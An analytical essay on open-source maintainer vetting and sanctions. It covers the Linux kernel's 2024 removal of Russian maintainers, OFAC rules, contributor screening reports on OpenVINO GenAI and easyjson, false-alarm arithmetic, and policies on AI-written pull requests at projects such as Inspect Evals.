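The current position is hard to defend for ordinary bug fixes. An SDN can download the corrected harness even if nobody discusses the fix with its employee, so refusing to discuss it withholds very little. It also means the project can't question the person who understands the bug. Small projects without lawyers may respond by rejecting anyone with a Russian or Iranian name, which is unfair to people the sanctions don't cover and may drive away the few who can check a safety tool in their language.

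Sanctions also do little to protect a project from sabotage. Checking names against a sanctions list would not have stopped Jia Tan or the thieves behind the malicious guardrails-ai release. Excluding a sanctioned company's staff may remove some people whom a hostile government could pressure, but that government could also pressure many people who appear on no list.

A narrow exemption would deal with most of these objections. OFAC could allow public discussion of general fixes to published code while still prohibiting payments, private support and work on an SDN's own products. Some cases would remain difficult, such as a connector for testing a sanctioned company's model, but OFAC could license those for safety research. OFAC could do much of this without new legislation, through guidance or a general licence, which permits a type of activity for everyone.

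## The removal of Russian maintainers from the Linux kernel

On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, proposed deleting 11 people from the kernel's list of maintainers. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls a computer's hardware. At least one of the 11 worked for a company on the SDN list. For most of the others, the only public evidence of an employer is an email address.

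### How a change reaches the kernel

The kernel's MAINTAINERS file lists who looks after each part of the kernel, including each driver (the code that runs a particular device). An entry lists any maintainers and reviewers, the files they cover, and usually a mailing list. It may also give a status, such as "Supported" if someone is paid to do the work or "Orphan" if nobody does it. Developers use the file to find out where to send changes. Being listed doesn't give anyone the power to alter the main repository.

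More than 100 maintainers keep their own repositories, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity*. A driver's maintainer adds a patch to one of these repositories and asks a more senior maintainer to pull it into another. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, normally pulls the patch into the main repository at the end. Each person who passes a patch along adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. These lines show who handled a change, but they don't prove anyone's identity or employer.

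The Linux Foundation employs both Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, and its lawyers advise kernel developers. It doesn't choose which patches Torvalds accepts.

In January 2026 the developers added a written plan in case the people who run the main repository can't or won't continue. If that happens, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of senior developers, has 72 hours to open a discussion with those who attended and the Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. The group has two weeks to announce what happens next. Dan Williams (2026), who submitted the document, calls it "a plan for a plan" because it names no successor. It also covers only the main repository, so it would not have applied to the drivers that lost their maintainers in 2024.

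### A two-sentence explanation

Kroah-Hartman explained in two sentences that he was removing the entries "due to various compliance requirements" and that they could return if the project received "sufficient documentation". Two days later he sent the change to Torvalds with other updates, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. It became part of a test version, 6.12-rc4. The next day Uytterhoeven (2024), a longtime kernel developer, asked what the two phrases meant and warned that such vague wording invited abuse.

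On 23 October Biscuit (2024) proposed restoring every entry and complained that nobody, not even the people affected, had reviewed the deletions on a public mailing list. Nine people endorsed the proposal, including Nikita Travkin, one of the 11.

Torvalds refused the same day. He blamed "Russian trolls" for the complaints, pointed to sanctions on Russia, and added that the requirements were "not just a US thing". He also wrote that, as a Finn, he was not going to support Russian aggression. Another developer asked Torvalds whether a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the countries involved. Torvalds (2024) answered no, but said he wasn't a lawyer and wouldn't repeat what lawyers had told him and other maintainers.

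Some of the messages Torvalds received were abusive. But Uytterhoeven had asked a reasonable question two days earlier, and Torvalds' reply didn't answer it. The reply also mixed a legal reason with a political one, which made it harder to tell which had led to the removals.

Bottomley (2024), another senior developer, published the legal advice on 24 October. Under this advice, a person "cannot be in the MAINTAINERS file" if their company is on the SDN list, is subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or is owned by a company on the list. Bottomley admitted that the developers should have been more open. He had no official role in the matter, but wrote that he was expressing the views of several people, whom he didn't name.

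The lawyers were still working on a longer policy. In December 2024, Uytterhoeven was still waiting for a public statement, written rules and an apology to anyone removed by mistake. Writing as geert in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?* (2024), Uytterhoeven added that leaders had apparently presented their reasons at the Maintainers Summit in September. If so, they had about a month to prepare a better explanation. The Linux Foundation published its general guidance in January 2025, but it did not discuss any of the 11 people.

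### What the 11 people lost

The deletions affected 26 sections of the file and removed 21 of them entirely. Nine of the 11 people were maintainers, and the other two were only reviewers. All 11 lost a public role, and developers looking up who should handle a patch would no longer find them.

A developer told The Insider that the removed maintainers could still propose changes and that other developers could put them back on the list. Kroah-Hartman also wrote, in a private reply that the recipient made public, that the decision affected only maintainers. Permission to propose changes may have been of little use to someone who worked for an SDN. The published advice warned of limits on any collaboration with them, and a developer whose reviewers can't reply to questions will struggle to get a complicated patch accepted.

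Serge Semin, listed in eight of the 26 sections, announced his departure on 24 October. Semin wrote that he had repeatedly asked a senior maintainer for the reason and had not received one. Bottomley apologised, thanked him, and offered to add him or any of the others to the kernel's credits file. Bottomley hoped that removing the names would satisfy the US Treasury, so that the project wouldn't also have to delete their existing code.

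To return, a person had to show that they didn't work for an SDN, and the Foundation's lawyers would check the evidence. Bottomley didn't say which documents would be enough. An employee could probably provide a letter from their employer, but a retired or self-employed hobbyist would have to prove that they had no employer. metux (2024) objected that this made people "guilty until proven otherwise". Strict liability gives lawyers a reason to want evidence, but it doesn't explain why nobody asked the 11 for it before removing them.

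### Who worked for a sanctioned company

| Address in the file | People | Sections | Public evidence about the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (Semin) | 1 | 8 | Bottomley confirmed that the employer was an SDN |
| SberDevices | 1 | 1 | The Insider describes it as a subsidiary of Sberbank, an SDN |
| NetUP | 2 | 6 | Company address only |
| Open Mobile Platform | 1 | 4 | Company address only |
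| Metrotek | 1 | 1 | Company address only |
| Moscow State University | 1 | 1 | University address only |
| Mail.ru, a public email service | 3 | 4 | None |
| Personal Russian domain | 1 | 1 | None |

Semin's case is the only established one. Bottomley didn't name the employer, but it was almost certainly Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip designer. The documentation for a Baikal sensor driver, which the kernel developer Andy Shevchenko later deleted, lists a company email address for Semin. The SberDevices case is a strong inference. The 50 percent rule would block SberDevices if Sberbank owned at least half of it, but a maintainer may still be listed under a company email address after leaving the job.

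The evidence about the other maintainers' employers is much weaker. heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* reported, citing Bottomley, that all of them worked directly or indirectly for sanctioned companies. But Bottomley had confirmed only Semin's employer and otherwise stated a general rule.

On a social network for kernel developers, tusooa and monsieuricon argued about whether the decision was racist. Monsieuricon, who holds a senior position at the Linux Foundation but was speaking personally, wrote that all the companies were under US and EU sanctions and directly involved with the Russian military. Another commenter disagreed, having searched public sources and found that the 11 maintainers worked on internet television, smart speakers, a phone operating system and university research. The commenter thought only Baikal, which had supplied computers to Russia's interior ministry,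 had even a possible link to the military.

Neither of them gave evidence for each person. The Foundation's lawyers may have had information they couldn't publish, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that the other removals were mistakes.

The email addresses suggest how someone compiled the list. sub2LWN (2024) noticed that Semin's was the only one outside Russia's .ru domain. A Mail.ru address reveals no more about a person's employer than a Gmail address does. Semin's employer, however, was already a known problem. In March 2023, a kernel developer had refused patches, apparently from Semin, because of discomfort with code from the sender's organisation or for its hardware. Most likely, somebody started with Russian addresses and added one person whose employer they knew. Nobody involved has confirmed this.

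### Was the removal justified?

The legal case for removal is strongest for Semin. Bottomley pointed out that all of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. A maintainer's job is also largely two-way discussion, which the Foundation advises against having with an SDN's staff.

Monsieuricon thought the risk fell mainly on large American companies whose employees work on the kernel. If one of these employees improved code that an SDN's employee maintained, OFAC might see the work as helping the SDN. The concern is plausible, since these companies have far more to lose than a volunteer, but monsieuricon isn't a lawyer and gave no example of OFAC taking this view.

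Monsieuricon also argued on moral grounds that developers whose employers supply the Russian military share responsibility for its war crimes. People who accept this could support removing those developers even if the law allowed them to stay. But the argument applies only to developers who work for such companies, which makes the missing evidence more important.

Harald Welte, a former kernel developer, criticized the decision in *On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers* (2024). He thought it discriminated against people for a nationality presumed from their names, addresses or employers. He would have accepted the removal of someone who was personally on a sanctions list if the change identified the list. This standard is too narrow for US law, because the Foundation is worried about helping a listed company by working with its staff. But the change could easily have cited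 the relevant list, which would have let other developers check the decision.

Welte also complained that nobody had explained whether the rules bound individual developers, the Foundation, or the companies that distribute Linux. The published advice didn't settle this. It was also unclear which lists counted. One developer found the Chinese company Huawei on a non-SDN list and asked what to do, since the advice covered any company "subject to an OFAC sanctions program". Bottomley replied that the lawyers didn't want to be drawn into such questions. His own rule of thumb was that only companies on the SDN list were a problem.

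The most useful legal criticism came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. In *Linux banned Russian contributors* (Sanders, 2024), Sanders, its lawyer, calls the removals "reasonable and understandable" but doesn't think the Conservancy's own projects need to do the same. Many people had blamed Executive Order 14071, which the US had recently extended to software services. Sanders points out that this order stops Americans from providing services to people in Russia, whereas Russian contributors send their work to American projects, and concludes that none of the sanctions on Russia prevents Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, the kernel's licence.

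Sanders and the Foundation disagree about whether reviewing somebody's patch is a service to that person. Sanders treats a contribution as something the project receives, while the Foundation worries about the advice that reviewers send back. If OFAC shares that worry, a project could accept an SDN employee's patches and still be unable to keep that person as a maintainer. OFAC hasn't settled the question, so both positions are defensible.

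The way the project carried out the removals is harder to defend. If the lawyers were worried about delay, the project could have suspended the entries and told the 11 people why on the same day. Publishing the rule would also have helped anyone wrongly included to object.

### What happened to the code

Three of the deleted sections covered drivers for chips made by Renesas, a Japanese company. The sections also listed mailing lists for the drivers, and without them, developers who changed a driver could forget to notify the people who followed it. Uytterhoeven, an experienced developer, noticed this on 21 October and asked for volunteers to take over. By 11 November, three weeks later, Uytterhoeven had found new maintainers for all three drivers and marked the drivers as "Supported". Kroah-Hartman approved the change, and Uytterhoeven sent it to a higher-level maintainer the next day.

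The kernel's version for Alpha, an old type of processor, lost one of its three maintainers. More than a year later, in November 2025, Turner (2025) asked Torvalds to add Magnus Lindholm as a new maintainer, but didn't link the appointment to the removal.

Baikal's code fared worst. In February 2026, Shevchenko removed its memory driver because the platform was "not going to be supported" (Shevchenko, 2026). Another of his patches, which Dunlap (2026) quotes, deleted 720 lines of code that helped parts of the chip communicate. It's FOSS's *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel* reports that Torvalds merged the first of the Baikal removals in April, for version 7.1. Anyone who runs Linux on the affected hardware will have to stay on version 6.18 or earlier.

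Semin had written most of this code, and it had gone without a maintainer since he left. But Baikal was already in serious trouble by then. Sanctions had cut it off from its manufacturer in 2022, it had lost 150,000 finished processors to a seizure in Taiwan, and it had filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Kernel developers had also started refusing its patches. Semin's removal probably made the deletion more likely, but the code might have been deleted anyway.

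Semin also maintained drivers for components designed by Synopsys, an American company. One of these drivers, for a disk controller, remains in the kernel without its Baikal-specific code. Removing a sanctioned company's employee can therefore affect code that has little to do with that company.

It isn't clear who took over most of the other deleted sections, which include a filesystem, two networking drivers and six sections for television hardware. The code stayed in the kernel, and the maintainers of the wider networking and media code could still accept changes to it. It is unclear whether any of the 11 have returned to the file.

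Some critics raised the possibility of a rival kernel, but no major fork seems to have followed. The Russian distribution ALT Linux keeps its own support for the Baikal-M, a different Baikal processor. Gnusarev (2026) posted 35 patches that add this support to version 6.18. The patches add a modest amount of code for one family of machines, and ALT Linux still takes the rest of the kernel from Torvalds' project.

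Nobody appears to have measured whether the removals caused more bugs or slower reviews. A fair study would have to compare the affected sections with similar ones that kept their maintainers. Only 26 sections were affected, and some of them cover old hardware that rarely changes, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

### If a safety tool lost one of its two maintainers

A smaller case, OpenBMC, is closer to the position of most safety tools. The project develops software for the controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely. In early 2022, several of its contributors from one company lost access to GitHub. Patrick Williams (2025), in *Update on some maintainers / contributors*, assumes this was because the company had appeared on a US sanctions list. OpenBMC's review system uses GitHub logins, so these contributors, some of whom were maintainers, could no longer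 submit or review code.

In October 2024, Williams told the community that the project was removing these maintainers from its lists. He said they could return if they regained access, and that the project's mailing list and chat server were still open to everyone. He also made himself the owner of the one affected repository and asked for a volunteer to replace him. His announcement was much clearer than the kernel's, but it came more than two years after the contributors had lost access.

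Both projects had other experienced people who could step in. Suppose instead that Dana and Omar maintain an evaluation harness without the support of a foundation or lawyer. Dana lives in the United States. Omar works for a company abroad and is the project's only owner on PyPI. OFAC then adds Omar's employer to the SDN list.

The removed kernel maintainers had no power over the main repository, but Omar controls who can publish the harness. If GitHub suspends Omar's account, he keeps his role on PyPI. Unless Dana already has permission to publish there, she may be able to fix a scoring error on GitHub but not release the fix.

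Asking Omar to transfer the project would mean discussing control of it with an SDN's employee, which is riskier than receiving an unsolicited patch. The Linux Foundation's guidance doesn't cover this case, so Dana would need legal advice before she replied. Every user would keep installing the old version until she got that advice.

If the project had already used Trusted Publishing, Dana could publish through its build pipeline without Omar's account. But if the project required a second person to approve every change, she would have to wait for a new reviewer or switch off the requirement. Switching it off would leave nobody to catch her mistakes or notice if a thief used her account.

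She would also be as short of help as Lasse Collin was at xz, and might promote the first useful stranger.

No maintainer of an AI safety tool is publicly known to have been removed because of sanctions, so this example is hypothetical, but the precautions are easy to take. A project with two maintainers can make both of them owners on PyPI, preferably while they have different employers, and choose as a reserve a third person who already knows the code. It has to do this before OFAC lists anyone's employer, because afterwards even discussing the handover could be a legal risk.

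## Vetting contributors by identity, affiliation and conduct

A maintainer in Dana's position needs help quickly and may not know the people who offer it. She can verify their legal identities, look into their employers, review their past work, or ask whether existing contributors know them. She can also skip these checks and limit what any newcomer can do.

| Method | What it checks | Main cost | What it misses |
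|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Whether a real, named person is behind the account | Documents or a meeting, and the loss of people who need anonymity | Real people with bad intentions, borrowed identities |
| Employer or state ties | Links to particular organisations, past or present | Research into private lives, many false alarms | Anyone who hides or invents a background |
| Record of past work | Whether earlier contributions were good | Months of reviewing | Patient attackers, work an AI model did |
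| Endorsement | Whether a trusted person knows the contributor | A smaller pool of candidates | Endorsers who are fooled or fake |
| Limits on access | Nothing about the person | Slower work for everyone | Misuse of whatever access remains |

Some projects don't ask for a legal name and accept a weaker form of identity. DebOps, which makes tools for managing Debian servers, ties AI-assisted commits to a valid OpenPGP key that others must be able to look up publicly. The key is a file that lets a person sign their work so that others can verify the signature. Others can then tell whether two commits came from the same keyholder, but not who that keyholder is, and Jia Tan could have created a key in minutes.

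A contributor's past work is easy to check because the project already has a record of it, and it is directly relevant to the job. Traces includes a log of how the only person with write access to a project called pi-mono set up a list of approved contributors, starting with people whose pull requests the project had already merged. Approval doesn't give them write access. The maintainer hopes to give the best of them more power later, and regards code from newcomers as a useful way to identify candidates.

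Endorsement worked well for TransformerLens, where each maintainer knew the next one personally. It is much less useful when the endorser is also a stranger, as with the accounts that pressed for a new maintainer at xz. None of these four checks helps once someone has stolen a vetted maintainer's access token.

Maintainers can limit access without judging the contributor. Since April 2021, GitHub (2021) has required maintainers to approve automated jobs on pull requests from first-time contributors, and it later let projects adjust the rule. Forgejo's *Security of Pull Requests*, the documentation for another code-hosting system, explains that a pull request can rewrite the instructions for such jobs and that its author may be malicious. Requiring approval delays honest newcomers a little, and if it applies only to a first contribution, an attacker can get past it by submitting one harmless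 fix.

### Strider's scores for OpenVINO GenAI

In August 2025 Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state-backed threats, published a report on the people behind open-source code. Its main example was OpenVINO GenAI, a toolkit for running generative AI models on ordinary computers. The toolkit doesn't test or filter models, so it isn't a safety tool, but it has the same sort of contributors as safety tools do.

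Strider's *Lying in wait* rates contributors from one (low) to four (high) for their connections to "high-risk entities". More than 21% of the toolkit's 100-plus contributors scored above zero. The report describes two of them, both maintainers with a score of four. They formerly worked for Russian companies that the US sanctioned between 2018 and 2023, and studied at a university that does research for Russia's defence ministry. Strider identifies no malicious code by either maintainer.

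Strider doesn't give the dates of the old jobs, so it isn't clear whether either person was still there when the US imposed sanctions. This matters because sanctions on a company don't apply to people who have left it. Strider also doesn't name the two people's current employers, who have far more influence over their work than former ones.

The scoring is proprietary, and the report doesn't explain how a contributor gets a one rather than a zero. A degree from a particular university might be enough. Strider also had a commercial reason to find a striking percentage, because the report introduces a product, Open Source Software Search, that does this screening.

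The report is more useful on what the two maintainers could do. One worked on the automation that builds, tests and releases the toolkit, and the other reviewed many changes to its core. A mistake or a stolen account in either role could do serious harm, but that is true of anyone with the same access. A company could learn this from the project's public history without researching anyone's career.

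Strider traced the toolkit to 62 other projects, including Hugging Face's transformers, which several safety tools use. It followed dependencies up to three steps and doesn't specify how many of these projects install the toolkit by default. The number therefore shows how widely other software refers to the toolkit, but is weak evidence of how many users run it.

Strider's case for screening people also rests on five earlier incidents, but only the xz backdoor involved a contributor who had won a project's trust. The others included an accidental flaw that attackers exploited and a set of fake packages uploaded to PyPI. Strider acknowledges that nobody has identified the xz contributor, who used the name Jia Tan, so anyone checking affiliations would have had no real career to examine.

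A second case in the report gives a more specific reason to consider employers. The owner of treelib, a small Python library, works for Alibaba Cloud. According to Strider, Alibaba Cloud reports software vulnerabilities to a Chinese government database that intelligence services can see. An employee who found a flaw might therefore alert the Chinese government before users had a fix. The same concern would apply to the Alibaba staff who built Qwen3Guard, but anyone who installs that classifier already knows Alibaba made it, so screening its contributors would add nothing.

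### easyjson and a current employer

Three months before Strider's report, the software security company Hunted Labs warned about easyjson, a library that helps programs written in the Go language read and write JSON, a common format for exchanging data. Hunted Labs' account, which users of a privacy forum reproduced and debated in *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can't Live Without*, says the package is apparently "owned, maintained, and controlled" by Moscow developers at VK, a large Russian internet company. Hunted Labs imagined several ways to abuse it, including a backdoor and a hidden off switch.

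Red Cell Partners' *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code* acknowledges that easyjson had no established vulnerabilities, but argues that VK's control of the package is itself a risk. It adds that Russian contributors made more than 85% of the commits. Red Cell is an investor in Hunted Labs, whose product Entercept had flagged the package, so this warning also comes from a company that could profit from it.

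Even so, the argument is stronger for easyjson than for OpenVINO GenAI. VK currently employs the easyjson maintainers, and its subsidiary Mail.ru owns the account that hosts the code. A manager could order a developer to publish a bad version, and the Russian government could pressure the manager. A former employer has no such authority over the maintainers of OpenVINO GenAI.

Sources describe VK's sanctions status differently. Tech Newsday's *Russian-Controlled Open Source Tool Raises Alarms Over U.S. Cybersecurity* (2025) calls VK a sanctioned company, while Hunted Labs said only that a member of its leadership was under US and EU sanctions. A sanctioned chief executive doesn't block a company under OFAC's 50 percent rule, which depends on ownership. Hunted Labs also wrote that state-owned entities control VK, so whether the rule blocks VK would depend on whether those entities are blocked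 and how much of the company they own.

Wired covered the finding under a headline about a "persistent" risk to the US. Anchore's *easyjson and foreign influence should we panic* replies that the right amount of panic is "not much". Anchore, which makes tools for listing and scanning software components, points out that the project openly gives its owner as Mail.ru and its location as Russia. A spy would be unlikely to disclose this. This is a good argument that easyjson did not begin as a plot, but a weaker one against coercion, since a government could pressure developers who had started out honestly.

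Anchore's practical objections are harder to answer. Many projects list no location, people can lie about theirs, and internet addresses are easy to disguise. Somebody would also have to decide which countries count as dangerous. On the forum, one user pointed to an easyjson contributor who appeared to be American. Another thought the company's links to the Kremlin mattered but warned against confusing a state-linked firm with Russians in general.

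Similar warnings followed about fast-glob, a JavaScript tool for finding files. Citing research by Hunted Labs, Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reports that the tool's only maintainer lives in Russia and works for the internet company Yandex. The tool is downloaded about 70 million times a week and is in at least 30 software packages at the US Defense Department. Anchore again saw no cause for concern. But a tool with that many users and one maintainer is fragile wherever the maintainer lives. The Defense Department could reduce the risk without having to establish the maintainer's intentions by keeping a reviewed copy of the tool and checking changes before updating it.

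### How much a flag reveals

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 contributors is malicious, and that a screen flags 80% of the malicious ones and 20% of everyone else. These rates are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones. Among 100,000 contributors, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
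| Honest | 19,980 | 79,920 | 99,900 |

The screen flags 20,060 people, of whom 80 are malicious. The same calculation for one flagged person is:

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.4%

A flagged contributor is four times as likely to be malicious as an average contributor, but about 250 of every 251 flagged contributors are honest.

Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, by UK AISI's count. At these rates, there is a 79% chance that none of 240 people is malicious, but the screen would still flag about 48 of them. Spending an hour investigating each flagged person would take more than a working week and would most likely find no one malicious.

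Strider's 21% is close to the 20% of honest people that the hypothetical screen flags, so a project with no attackers could produce a similar figure. The assumed 80% detection rate is also optimistic for a screen based on employers, because the attackers who most need catching can invent a clean history.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. In each row below, the screen still catches 80% of malicious people.

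| Malicious people among those screened | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | 35% |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 62% |

The 0.15% comes from Nealon's search for unreviewed self-merges, which flagged three honest people among about 2,000. The search would probably do worse on an attacker other than Jia Tan, but the result suggests that a narrow search for risky behaviour can flag far fewer honest people than a broad search for foreign connections.

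The rows with an attacker rate of 1 in 50 represent people who are about to receive a publishing right. The true rate is unknown and may be quite different, but it is probably higher than among all contributors, because an attacker has to seek power over a project and most contributors never do. Checks at this stage also involve fewer people. Even at a rate of 1 in 50, if a screen flags 20% of honest candidates, more than nine in ten flagged candidates would be innocent, so a maintainer should treat a flag as a reason to ask a question, not to refuse.

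### AI-written contributions

A long record of careful work used to be hard to fake. AI models have made it easier, as Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, explains in its policy on AI contributions. AI-written submissions take little effort to produce and a lot to review. Because models are good at imitating people who have worked hard, maintainers often feel they should give the sender the benefit of the doubt and more feedback than the work deserves. Linebender still didn't ban AI-written code, because some of it is very good.

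*OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) describes popular projects that refuse all outside contributions and others that quickly ban people who send bad ones. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests completely or accept them only from collaborators, Danjou reports in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. A GitHub director explained that contributions now took less effort to create but no less effort to review.

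Jazzband, a collective that gave all its members access to its projects, decided to close. Jannis Leidel wrote in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that Jazzband's design had assumed the worst that could happen was a member accidentally merging the wrong pull request. Leidel said a flood of AI-generated spam had made open membership untenable. Leidel also mentioned that curl, a data transfer program, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after fewer than 5% of them turned out to be real.

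Leidel's figure that 1 in 10 AI-generated pull requests is good enough is less reliable. Danjou traces the same number to one engineer who works on an AI framework, so both figures are probably that person's estimate. Other projects may have had very different experiences.

Most of this evidence concerns wasted time rather than infiltration. Spam matters for security mainly because it tires reviewers and makes them more likely to welcome a competent helper. Better models could reduce obviously bad code while making vetting harder. If an agent can write two years' worth of sound patches in a few weeks, those patches still improve the project, but they are poor evidence about the person who sent them.

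Some projects have responded by checking the proposal before they look at the code. In *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators*, a discussion among developers of the web framework Django, one participant describes a program that automatically closes pull requests that don't link to an accepted ticket, except for tiny changes. Someone on the project therefore has to agree that a problem exists before a reviewer looks at a fix. The rule applies regardless of a contributor's reputation, although an AI agent can presumably write tickets too.

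Inspect Evals encouraged contributors to use coding agents but required a person to review and test the code. Agents had to open pull requests as drafts, and contributors had to answer human reviewers in their own words. Conversation is one of the main ways maintainers get to know people, so this last rule preserves evidence that patches can't replace, though it depends on contributors being honest about whether they wrote their replies themselves.

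### Approved contributors at Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals later stopped accepting pull requests from people it had not approved. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, includes the notice. The contribution guide still invited bug fixes from anyone after the project stopped taking new evaluations on 8 May, so the rule probably began between 8 May and 25 September. It was still in force in the 23 November release.

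The notice gives no reason for the rule and doesn't explain who approves contributors, what they look for, or how to apply. The most likely reason is workload. In 2025 the team had promised a first response to every pull request within three days and a follow-up within 24 hours, according to its Manifund appeal, but it didn't have the staff to keep that promise. The project's published reasons for creating the register also included quality checks and compatibility, but those apply to new evaluations and don't explain why it would reject a small bug fix. Concerns about AI-written pull requests or security may also have contributed.

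Generality Labs says people without approval can still report a bug and upload a log that demonstrates it. This is sensible because the team can use the log to judge how serious the problem is without reviewing a stranger's code, and someone the project trusts can write the fix. An engineer at the UK AI Security Institute credited bug reports from Inspect Evals users with helping to guide the development of Inspect. Logs from strangers still need some caution, because until October 2026 rescoring one in Inspect could run a Python file that arrived alongside it.

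The register's own checks mainly cover the code a submission points to. Inspect Evals limits each submission to ten entries and confirms that the repository is public and the pinned commit exists. Anthropic's Claude then checks whether the evaluation contains code that steals credentials, mines cryptocurrency or runs arbitrary commands, and whether it would run a model's code directly on the user's machine. A failed review blocks the entry unless a maintainer overrides it, and the submitter can appeal.

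This security review doesn't run if a submission changes only the reported results or the list of people responsible for an evaluation. A human reviewer still has to merge the change, and the people on the list normally get a message first. Because these changes get no security review, the human reviewer should check especially carefully for false scores and new names.

Approval in advance protects the main repository from casual attackers and saves reviewers' time. It wouldn't stop someone like Jia Tan, who would probably have earned approval, or a thief using an approved person's account. It also makes it harder for strangers to contribute. Several outside contributors praised the project's quick, helpful reviews in 2025, and the volunteer programme that *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* describes gave newcomers a way in. A stranger who sees the new notice has no comparable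 public route, which favours people who already know somebody on the team.

The rule's effect on the project is unclear. Generality Labs could assess it by comparing the number of first-time contributors, the time to fix a reported bug, and the number of faulty changes before and after the rule. A fall in pull requests alone would prove little, because the project had already sent new evaluations elsewhere.

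### Nationality, privacy and lost contributors

Screening contributors for foreign ties can easily turn into screening by nationality. Someone who grew up in Nizhny Novgorod or Shanghai is likely to have attended a university or worked for a company with some link to the state, while the same search might find fewer links for an equally trustworthy person from Toronto. An attacker can falsely claim to be from Toronto, so a rule based on nationality mostly burdens people who tell the truth about where they come from.

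Vetting contributors publicly also exposes them. Strider shortened the names of the people it described but printed the usernames of the two OpenVINO GenAI maintainers, so anyone could find the accounts it associated with Russian intelligence suppliers. The report includes no response from either maintainer. A developer who has left a country for political reasons might have even more to fear from a public file on their past.

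Dropping maintainers can damage a project immediately. If OpenVINO GenAI had dropped its two maintainers, it would have lost one person who understood its release system and another who knew its core, to guard against something that neither is known to have planned. Safety tools have few maintainers to spare. They also need people who can tell whether a classifier works in Russian or Chinese, and many of those people have studied or worked in Russia or China.

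Background checks make more sense for some users than for the projects themselves. A defence ministry has secrets that a foreign government wants, and can reasonably avoid automatic updates from a company which that government controls. It can use a reviewed copy of the code instead, without asking the project to expel anyone. For a volunteer project, a contributor's current employment matters only if sanctions law may apply or if an employer could direct the work of someone with publishing rights.

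The maintainers of a small safety tool could ask every future maintainer the same few questions, wherever they come from: who employs them, who has worked with them before, and whether they will talk by video. The answers can be false, so the project should still require a second person to approve releases. Dana could let a stranger fix scoring bugs for months without knowing their background, as long as she reviews each fix and keeps the right to publish releases to herself until she has someone to share it with.
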